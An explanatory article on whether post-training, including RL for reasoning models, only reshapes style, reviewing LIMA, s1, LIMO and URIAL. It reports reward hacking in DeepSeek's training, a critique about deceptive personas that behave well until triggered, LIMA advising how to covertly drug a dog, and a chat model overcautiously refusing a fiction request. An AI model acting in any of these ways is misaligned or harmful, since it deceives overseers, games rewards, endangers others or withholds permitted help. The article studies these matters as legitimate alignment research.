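# The superficial alignment hypothesis and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

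## What the hypothesis claims and how reasoning models are trained

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly settles the style and format of its replies. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023) after building a chat assistant from only 1,000 examples. Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on a different kind of later training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether the hypothesis also holds for this kind of training.

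### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities are its token distribution at that position. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

In pretraining, developers run the model over text from the web, books and code, and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

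During pretraining, a model might see this exercise on a school worksheet: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left?" The next text could be the answer, 28, or the following exercise, and training raises the probability of whichever it was. The objective doesn't reward correct answers as such, but a model that can do some arithmetic will predict answer keys and worked solutions better than one that can't, so the model learns arithmetic as a by-product.

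A model with only this training is a base model, and it makes an awkward assistant. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert, who has trained many open models at the Allen Institute for AI, prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar note for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the institute made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both models give the right name but differ in the text around it, which is the sort of change the hypothesis describes best.

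### Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback

All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts, pair each with a good response, and train the model to predict that response token by token. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining; only the text differs. The example response for the baker's exercise might be "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 20 = 28, so 28 rolls are left." Training raises the probability of each of those tokens, with no credit for reaching 28 in other words.

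Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a model using judgments of whole responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Then, for 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

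Suppose the model has written two answers to the baker's exercise, one that shows the working and one that is just "28". A contractor picks the first. The reward model then learns to score it higher, under a rule that turns the gap between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of the time. The score is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, since a tidy, confident solution that arrives at 26 can outscore a clumsy one that arrives at 28.

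Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result doesn't show whether the smaller model had become more capable or only better at presenting what it could already do.

### KL divergence

Because the reward model makes mistakes, a language model that chases its score too hard will end up exploiting them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

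expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The number β sets how strong the penalty is. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability and summed over all possible tokens.

Suppose that after "48 − 20 = 28." a model can continue only with "So" or "Wait". Before training it gives "So" a probability of 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1; afterwards it gives each 0.5. "So" contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 and "Wait" contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80. The KL divergence is their sum, 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If training had changed nothing, it would be zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.37 instead, which is why KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. The divergences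 at each position add up over a whole response, so a small change per token can become a large one in an answer thousands of tokens long.

Two models can be close by this measure and still differ in an important way, because it depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not their meaning. Suppose one of the two tokens opens a harmful reply, and training raises its probability from 0.1% to 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.014 nats, a small fraction of the figure for "So" and "Wait", but the harmful reply is now ten times as common.

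### Rewarding correct answers

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so training needs no model of human taste. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such tasks, also called outcome-based RL. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking function. For the baker's exercise, the function compares the final number with 28 and gives a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise.

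The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, it skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied outcome-based RL directly to a base model. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags. A correct answer earned reward, and so did keeping to the format, but DeepSeek put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. For every question the model wrote 16 complete responses, or rollouts, and the algorithm compared them with one another:

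advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 rollouts reach 28 and each success gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the four correct rollouts more probable and every token in the other twelve less probable, including tokens in steps that had nothing to do with success. A rollout that reached 28 through two errors that cancelled out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

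But if all 16 rollouts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The model has to answer correctly at least occasionally before this kind of training can make correct answers frequent. That is one reason to suspect that the method draws out existing abilities, but it is not conclusive, since a model that improves on easier questions may begin to succeed on harder ones.

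During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer and came to include checks and second attempts. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. Models trained in this way to write a long chain of thought before answering are called reasoning models.

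R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages. It began with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of example conversations, followed by outcome-based RL, more supervised fine-tuning, and a second round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second RL round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns reward in ways the designers did not intend. A finished reasoning model like R1 is therefore shaped by both imitation and reward. Experiments on R1 do not isolate the effect of outcome-based RL, so R1-Zero is better suited to studying it.

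RL training for reasoning models also does less than classic RLHF to keep the model close to its starting point. R1-Zero's training used a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to a recent copy of itself. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. He adds that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without one, because it learns from text the model itself produced.

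### What the hypothesis covers

Zhou and colleagues defined the hypothesis in 2023 as the claim that a model gains what it knows and can do "almost entirely" in pretraining. Alignment then only has to show the model which "subdistribution of formats" its replies to users should come from. They use "alignment" in the narrow sense of training a model to respond usefully to people, not the wider sense, common in AI safety, of giving a system the right goals. "Almost entirely" leaves room for some later learning but doesn't specify how much. A "subdistribution of formats" is one region of all the text a base model can produce. For example, a base model can continue the baker's exercise as a worksheet, a forum thread or a patient explanation, and post-training makes the explanation the default.

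A corollary of the definition is that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough for it. That can be tested, which is much of its appeal. But a small set that produces a good chat assistant shows that those examples were enough for chat, not that more training, or a different kind of training, would add nothing.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hypothesis's key terms were never precisely defined. As a result, supporters and critics have often failed to address each other's arguments. Supporters cite how few examples can adapt a model, how few parameters need to change, or how well a carefully designed prompt works without training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving as post-training continues, which they take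 to mean that the model did not already have the ability.

Discussions of the hypothesis tend to conflate three claims: that post-training adds little knowledge, that it adds little ability, and that it changes dispositions little. In the baker's exercise, knowledge includes the fact that 4 × 12 is 48. Ability is the capacity to work through a problem of several steps and reach the right answer. A disposition is what the model tends to do in a given kind of situation, such as whether it works the problem out or copies the result when an answer key is available.

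Most of the dispute over reasoning models is about ability, a word people use in different ways. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of sixteen and the trained model solves it in fifteen, some will call that a new ability and others will say that training made an old one reliable. The second view is called elicitation. Lambert long favoured it as an account of post-training in general, but his textbook now confines it mainly to lighter recipes and calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. He bases this partly on the growing scale of RL. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model, and he expects post-training compute to keep rising. However, the amount of compute used is weak evidence about what a model learned, and in his 2026 talk Lambert still treated it as an open question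 whether larger RL runs teach new abilities or elicit more of the old ones.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, applying the hypothesis to supervised fine-tuning but not to reasoning. It concludes that a little fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer, and the RL that follows improves the reasoning itself. Its experiments used a base model with only about a billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for large models.

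The claim about dispositions extends the original definition, which covers a model's knowledge and capabilities but does not cover what the model tends to do with them. Evidence for the claim about knowledge and capabilities is not evidence for the claim about dispositions, or vice versa. For example, a model that could copy from an answer key before training can still do so afterwards, but training may have changed how often it does. The rate could rise from almost never to nearly every time without any gain in knowledge or ability.

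### Why it matters for safety

One view is that it would be reassuring if outcome-based RL were superficial, in the sense that it mainly selects among things a base model could already do. A base model learns from human writing. If later training leaves most of what it learned in place, the reasoning model may keep the dispositions that came from people, including the human-like personas the base model learned to imitate.

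The other answer is that it is a reason to worry, because safety training is also post-training and may be just as superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, can easily remove alignment that took extensive resources to put in. Models are also pretrained on human writing, which contains plenty of cheating and deceit, and training that selects among pretrained behaviours could make a rare, harmful one common.

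## LIMA: a chat assistant from 1,000 examples

Before LIMA, developers fine-tuned chat assistants sometimes on millions of examples, and companies such as OpenAI then added RLHF. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to see how much of this training a strong base model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA 65B, on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment".

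### The experiment

The team collected 750 of the examples from the web: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They favoured highly rated Stack Exchange answers and removed any that were too short, too long or in the first person. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, though they described all 250 as hand-written. The prompts covered many subjects, while the replies kept to the tone of a helpful assistant. The 1,000 examples totalled about 750,000 tokens, roughly the length of six novels.

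For the test, the team gathered 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of team members. LIMA and five rival assistants each answered every prompt once. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with a rival's and either picked the better one or marked neither as significantly better. Zhou and colleagues reported these results:

| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Rival preferred |
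|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative, because the team trained it from the same LLaMA model, using 52,000 automatically generated examples. Crowd workers preferred LIMA's answers twice as often as Alpaca's, although LIMA was trained on a fiftieth as many examples. The other four assistants had different base models. GPT-4 may have won because of better pretraining, which would fit the hypothesis, or because of more extensive post-training, which would not. The difference in base models also means that LIMA's lead over DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing.

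A smaller experiment on conversation supports the hypothesis better than the preference votes do. All 1,000 examples had one prompt and one reply, and in 6 of 10 live conversations LIMA failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. The team then added 30 example dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Ten conversations give only rough figures, but 30 dialogues are surely too few to teach a model conversation from scratch.

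### Quality, diversity and quantity

To find out what made the examples work, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on sets that differed in quality, diversity or size. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The average grade was half a point lower with 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples than with 2,000 filtered for quality. The filtered Stack Exchange data, which has more varied prompts, also led to higher grades than the same amount of wikiHow data, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, though the two sites differ in more than diversity. Grades stayed flat as the training set grew sixteenfold.

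Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 malicious ones. It did worse when the malicious intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog planned to slip something into its food and asked what would "look natural". LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. LIMA's training gave it a consistent tone but did not make it refuse reliably. The comparison is uneven, though, because all 1,000 examples demonstrated the tone and only 13 demonstrated refusal.

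### What a small training set can show

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if a few examples were enough, the model must already have had nearly everything else. This is hard to dispute for knowledge. LIMA could explain how to make shakshuka and describe the Apollo 11 landing, and 1,000 examples can contain only a small fraction of the facts needed to answer such a range of questions.

The inference is weaker for ability. A pupil who can multiply and subtract may learn long division from one page of worked examples. The page can be short because the pupil already knows so much, but they still couldn't do long division before reading it. Fine-tuning might likewise combine old skills into a new one. Ruling this out would require knowing what LLaMA 65B could do before fine-tuning, and LIMA's preference study did not include the base model. Later researchers compared base and chat models token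 by token.

The flat grades in the quantity experiment have a similar weakness. ChatGPT graded how helpful the answers seemed, and those grades can stay flat while more of the answers become correct.

### Objections on LessWrong

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment* criticized LIMA in detail on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk. Its author had wanted the hypothesis to be true, because it suggested that developers could build a safe and competent system by fine-tuning a base model on a curated set of safe answers. But the author thought the LIMA results were too weak to support it.

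One complaint was about how the LIMA paper counts ties. Its abstract reports that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, but this combines 18% wins with 25% ties. Counted the same way, GPT-4 did at least as well as LIMA in 82% of cases. The critic estimated the results without ties, assuming that the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve and that ties come from the middle of it. LIMA would then win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 34% with Claude, 45% with Bard, 54% with DaVinci003 and 64% with Alpaca. So LIMA would still beat Alpaca, which is the comparison that matters most for the hypothesis.

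The critic also objected that the team had run no standard benchmarks, so nobody could tell how often LIMA's answers were correct. As for safety, the team had written most of the test prompts themselves and had not given the sensitive ones to rival models for comparison. Only 30 prompts were sensitive. Even if LIMA had answered all of them safely, its true failure rate on such prompts could have been almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

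The last objection was to the hypothesis itself. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them harmful. A set of good answers is what an honest assistant would write, but a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger appears would write the same answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the argument precise:

P(deceptive | examples) / P(honest | examples) = [P(deceptive) / P(honest)] × [P(examples | deceptive) / P(examples | honest)]

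If both personas are equally likely to produce the examples, the last fraction is 1, so training doesn't change the odds, even with more examples of the same kind.

The argument shows that good examples alone can't rule out every harmful persona, but it doesn't show that such personas are common. The examples do count against openly abusive characters, who would not write such answers. Fine-tuning also doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. RLHF may not rule out every harmful persona either, because it scores only the answers a model gives during training, and a harmful persona that behaved well throughout would earn the same reward as an honest one. The critic thought RLHF could in theory avoid this problem, because it trains the model to do something other than predict text.

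In the comments, one reader replied that the hypothesis had never promised to eliminate harmful answers, so the argument about deceptive characters did not address it. The critic answered that the argument was against the corollary, that a small set of examples can tune a model "sufficiently", and conceded that Zhou and colleagues had not defined the word. If giving safe answers 80% of the time is sufficient, the objection fails. Others defended the use of human judges because benchmark questions can leak into training data, and said that several of the proposed benchmarks test capability, which alignment training rarely improves. Another reader said "99.7% aligned" could mean that 99.7% of answers are good, or that there is a 99.7% chance the system is safe whatever anyone asks it. LIMA's results are almost entirely about the first meaning.

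### Style and reasoning improve at different rates

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the benchmarks that LIMA lacked. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where they had enough data. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following instructions and questions that require chaining several facts together. On each task, accuracy P rose with the number of examples D along a power law:

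P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b sets how slowly accuracy rises. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy from 30% to about 48%, and another tenfold increase would raise it to about 75%. A third tenfold increase would push it past 100%, so the law can only hold over a limited range. Within that range, each additional example adds less than the one before, but accuracy keeps rising, unlike that of a model that learns a format from a few examples and then stops improving.

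To separate style from reasoning, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. After training on just 100 examples, Llama 3 models had largely learned the required format, but their errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall as the team added data. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis describes style well but is "at best, an over-simplification" of what post-training does.

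They also tested Zhou and colleagues' measure of success. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of word problems like the baker's exercise. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the mathematics-trained one 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the other 0.24% of the time. Such preference judgements are not always this misleading, since GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model on the fact-chaining questions, but they made up most of the evidence for LIMA.

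The same study shows that fine-tuning can add knowledge. The team collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and trained models on them. A model first trained on questions that require combining several facts learned and used the new facts better than the base model did. The hypothesis allows fine-tuning to add a little knowledge, and 100 news events are a tiny addition.

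The gains in accuracy could come from new ability or from elicitation. Raghavendra's later summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs is consistent with both. He wrote that many of a base model's capabilities are hidden and hard to use, that a little SFT gives it a step-by-step style of reasoning, and that further SFT brings small gains relative to the cost of the data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied to such criticisms in 2026 with a measure of how much information a model needs to reach a given score.

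### Elicitation that is not superficial

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepted that behaviour comes mostly from pretraining but denied that post-training is superficial. He described post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compared it to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine and then gain much speed from aerodynamics and other adjustments. His group had raised the average evaluation score of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training and leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

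Lambert agreed with LIMA that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. But he said the improvement appears mainly on chat evaluations and often doesn't carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on the LIMA data alone. He separated the question of where a behaviour came from from that of how much difference it makes, because making a rare behaviour reliable can greatly improve a model's results.

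He saw reinforcement learning as the best support for his view. Developers had tried to teach mathematics with millions of worked solutions, but RL on a few thousand problems produced better results, which suggested to him that the model already had the ability. The difference in the amount of data is smaller than it sounds, because many rollouts per problem can turn a few thousand problems into a very large amount of training text. Lambert also admitted that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and said it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That may be a sensible working rule, but it assumes that the skill came from pretraining, which is the point in dispute.

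### The same recipe for reasoning

Early in 2025, two teams tried LIMA's approach on competition mathematics. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) used 1,000 problems with long solutions written by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used 800, with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models. Both teams fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on MATH500, a broader set of 500 competition problems.

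| Model | Examples | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| LIMO | 800 | 16.5% → 63.3% | 79.4% → 95.6% |

The two teams report scores for the same starting model that are about three AIME problems apart, so small differences between s1 and LIMO are weak evidence that either is better. The gains over the starting model are much larger. The s1 team raised its model's AIME score further, to 56.7%, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

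Several details suggest that the examples mainly taught a way of working. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set as correct, and kept the rest because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Ye and colleagues ranked solutions partly by surface features: length, words such as "check" and "verify", tentative words such as "perhaps", and connectives such as "therefore". Models trained on higher-ranked solutions to the same problems did better. The s1 team compared its result to the superficial alignment hypothesis and suggested that the ability to reason was already in the model and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

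The choice of examples mattered, as it had for LIMA. In the s1 experiments, training on 1,000 randomly chosen problems gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, while training on all 59,000 in the original pool gave 53.3%, about the same as training on the best 1,000. LIMO, however, improved somewhat with more data, scoring 57.5% on AIME with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000.

The recipe also depends heavily on the model it starts from. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture, on the same 800 examples, it scored only 9.2% on AIME. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. Size also mattered. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5% after the same training, and one with 72 billion scored 68.3%. The hypothesis would predict these results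 if the examples draw on abilities that weaker models lack. But both 32B models were chat models that had already been through post-training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the test problems. Both teams removed overlaps between their own examples and the tests, but they couldn't do this for Alibaba's pretraining data. The project log, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), reports that an early version trained on 817 examples scored 44.6% on the 2025 AIME soon after that exam took place, which is some evidence against this explanation.

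The source of the solutions also matters. One of the models that LIMO learned from was R1, which DeepSeek had produced with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that s1.1, a later version of s1, replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. A few hundred of these solutions were enough for Qwen2.5 to learn the method by imitation. If R1 had learned something new during reinforcement learning, its solutions could have passed that on too, so the small size of the datasets doesn't show whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities.

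## URIAL: comparing base and chat models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) directly examined what base models can do before fine-tuning, which a small training set can't show. They checked, for each token in a chat model's answers, whether the base model would have chosen the same one. They then tried to make base models behave like chat assistants using only a prompt, a method they named URIAL.

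### How the comparison works

The chat model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which means it always outputs its most probable token. For each token in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the question and all the preceding tokens of the answer, and check where the chat model's token ranks in the base model's predictions. They call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

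Suppose a chat model answers the baker's exercise with "Sure! There are 28 rolls left." The ranks in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern the team found.

| Chat model's token | Base model's first choice | Base rank of the chat model's token | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 28 | 35 | shifted |
| ! | ! | 1 | unshifted |
| There | The | 2 | marginal |
| are | are | 1 | unshifted |
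| 28 | 28 | 1 | unshifted |
| rolls | rolls | 1 | unshifted |
| left | left | 1 | unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | unshifted |

Six of the eight positions (75%) are unshifted. The base model would have started with the number, but after "Sure!" its top prediction matches almost every remaining token.

A real example shows how much the ranks leave out. Asked who created Superman, Llama 2 Chat named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the two models gave these probabilities:

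| Next token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| artists | 13.19% | 48.35% |
| writers | 58.21% | 45.42% |
| cre (the start of "creators") | 16.42% | 3.29% |
| authors | 5.95% | 2.77% |

"Artists" is the base model's third choice, so the position is marginal. For these four tokens alone, the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model is about 0.44 nats, nearly as much as in the earlier example with "So" and "Wait". But in the chat model, "writers" was only three percentage points less likely than "artists". If it had been slightly more likely instead, the position would have counted as unshifted, with almost the same probabilities. Ranks also don't capture all changes in confidence. A token that goes from 40% to 95% can be the first choice both before and after training.

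### Which tokens shift

Lin and colleagues compared the models on 1,000 prompts. On average, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the token was among its top three at 92.2%. They tested three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with both SFT and RLHF; Llama 2 and Vicuna, which had only SFT; and the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. They report that 5 to 7% of positions in these pairs were shifted, but give 5 to 8% in their conclusion, which fits the 92.2% better.

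Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic. Some, such as "Thank", "Hello" and "Great", open a reply politely. Others introduce a list, or begin the word "Remember" in a closing reminder. Others are used to refuse or warn, such as "cannot", "sorry", "However" and the first part of "apologize". Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. When Llama 2 Chat answered a question about the smallest breed of dog, the base model agreed on "Chihuahua" and on the tokens for its weight and length.

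The differences between the two models also shrank later in the answer. The average rank of the chat model's token among the base model's predictions fell below 5 soon after the fifth position. KL divergence also fell, and the probability the base model gave to the chat model's token rose close to 1 near the end. The team concluded that alignment training mainly teaches the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from pretraining.

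This is more direct evidence about knowledge than LIMA gave. If the base model already ranks "Chihuahua" first, fine-tuning didn't have to teach it the answer. But two models that agree at most positions can still write different answers. If each token matched with a probability of 0.777, independently of the others, the base model's chance of reproducing a 20-token answer by greedy decoding would be 0.777^20, or about 0.6%. A single different token, such as "cannot", can turn an answer into a refusal.

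### The chat model's words in the prompt

The main weakness of the method is that the base model never has to write the answer itself. At every position, it predicts the next token from the chat model's text up to that point, and this prefix already contains much of the behaviour that the comparison is meant to trace. Without such a prefix, base models often failed to answer, but after "Thank you for asking! The", Llama 2 could write a fluent answer to the question about dogs.

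This matters little for facts, because a greeting doesn't contain the name of a breed, but it matters more for problems with several steps. Suppose the chat model begins the baker's exercise with "First, find how many rolls there were: 4 × 12 =". The base model will probably rank "48" first, and the comparison counts this as agreement. But the chat model's text had already set up multiplying before subtracting, and the base model might have started by taking 20 from 12. If post-training taught the chat model to choose a good plan, and the choice showed in only one or two tokens, nearly every position in the solution would still be unshifted. Researchers later ran the same comparison on reasoning models, where the problem is more serious because answers can contain thousands of tokens.

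The differences may shrink at later positions because those positions need less of what the chat model learned, as the team believed. They may also shrink because the base model has a longer prefix of the chat model's text to predict from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Llama 2 Chat's input included its standard system prompt, which is placed before the conversation and contains instructions to be helpful, honest and safe. The base model's input was only a bare template with the question and the start of the answer. Some of the shifts could therefore come from the chat model's instructions rather than its training.

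### An assistant made by prompting

URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment) tests the base model without this help, since the model has to write the whole answer. It places the same 1,011-token text before every question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The text opens with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, including permission to decline controversial topics. Three sample exchanges follow. In one, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the reply declines, sympathizes and suggests going to the authorities. The other two are about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights and about common types of renewable energy. Both of these answers begin with a greeting, go through numbered points and end by inviting or offering more questions.

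Lin and colleagues tested the method on their 1,000 prompts, 800 of them ordinary requests and 200 designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4 graded the ordinary answers for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the others for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Base model | Bare template | URIAL | Fine-tuned chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
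| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, URIAL's prompt did slightly better than the developers' fine-tuning. People who compared 100 pairs of answers saw no difference in more than 70% of cases, and otherwise preferred URIAL's answer about twice as often as the fine-tuned model's.

Style accounted for much of this gain. Three sample exchanges with short, plain answers and no instructions raised the Llama 2 7B average only from 2.90 to 3.18. Answers score higher on engagement and clarity when they have the tone and layout that URIAL's examples demonstrate, so the choice of test explains part of the result. But the grade for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.14 with the bare template to 4.16 with URIAL, and URIAL's examples, even more than LIMA's, were too few to have supplied the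 facts.

The team also found cases where fine-tuning made a model worse. Mistral's fine-tuned model wrongly denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name, Meta Platforms. Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, but the base model with URIAL suggested ten. These are single cases, but they show that post-training can keep a model from using what it learned in pretraining.

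Lin and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might still be necessary for programming, mathematics, and agents that act in an environment. The open models they tested were weak at programming and mathematics, with or without URIAL. URIAL's best results therefore provide little evidence about reasoning models, whose training concentrates on those two subjects.

### Where prompting falls behind

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, an established benchmark in which GPT-4 grades the answer to a question and then the answer to a follow-up. Only 8% of the prompts in the original study had come from MT-Bench. Fine-tuned models had the higher average in all nine pairs. These four pairs include the two in which URIAL did better on the first question:

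| Base model | First question: URIAL / fine-tuned | Follow-up: URIAL / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

Lin and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning matters less when the base model is strong. The newer results don't fit this suggestion well. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 are stronger than Llama 2 70B, but URIAL fell further behind their fine-tuned versions. Perhaps developers had become better at post-training by then, which could widen the gap even if the base models had also improved.

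The follow-up scores are low partly because the prompt's examples all stop after one reply. When the researchers extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the fine-tuned version's 7.73. LIMA had similarly improved after its developers added 30 dialogues.

URIAL's examples also contributed less than they seemed to. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model already scored 6.61 on the first question, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. The base model did much worse when the program sampled freely from its whole token distribution, while the fine-tuned model gave good answers under nearly all settings. You can't detect this difference by comparing token ranks, because a base model may rank a good token first and still give a lot of probability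 to bad ones. Fine-tuning makes the program less likely to draw a bad token, and so elicits good answers that the base model could already produce.

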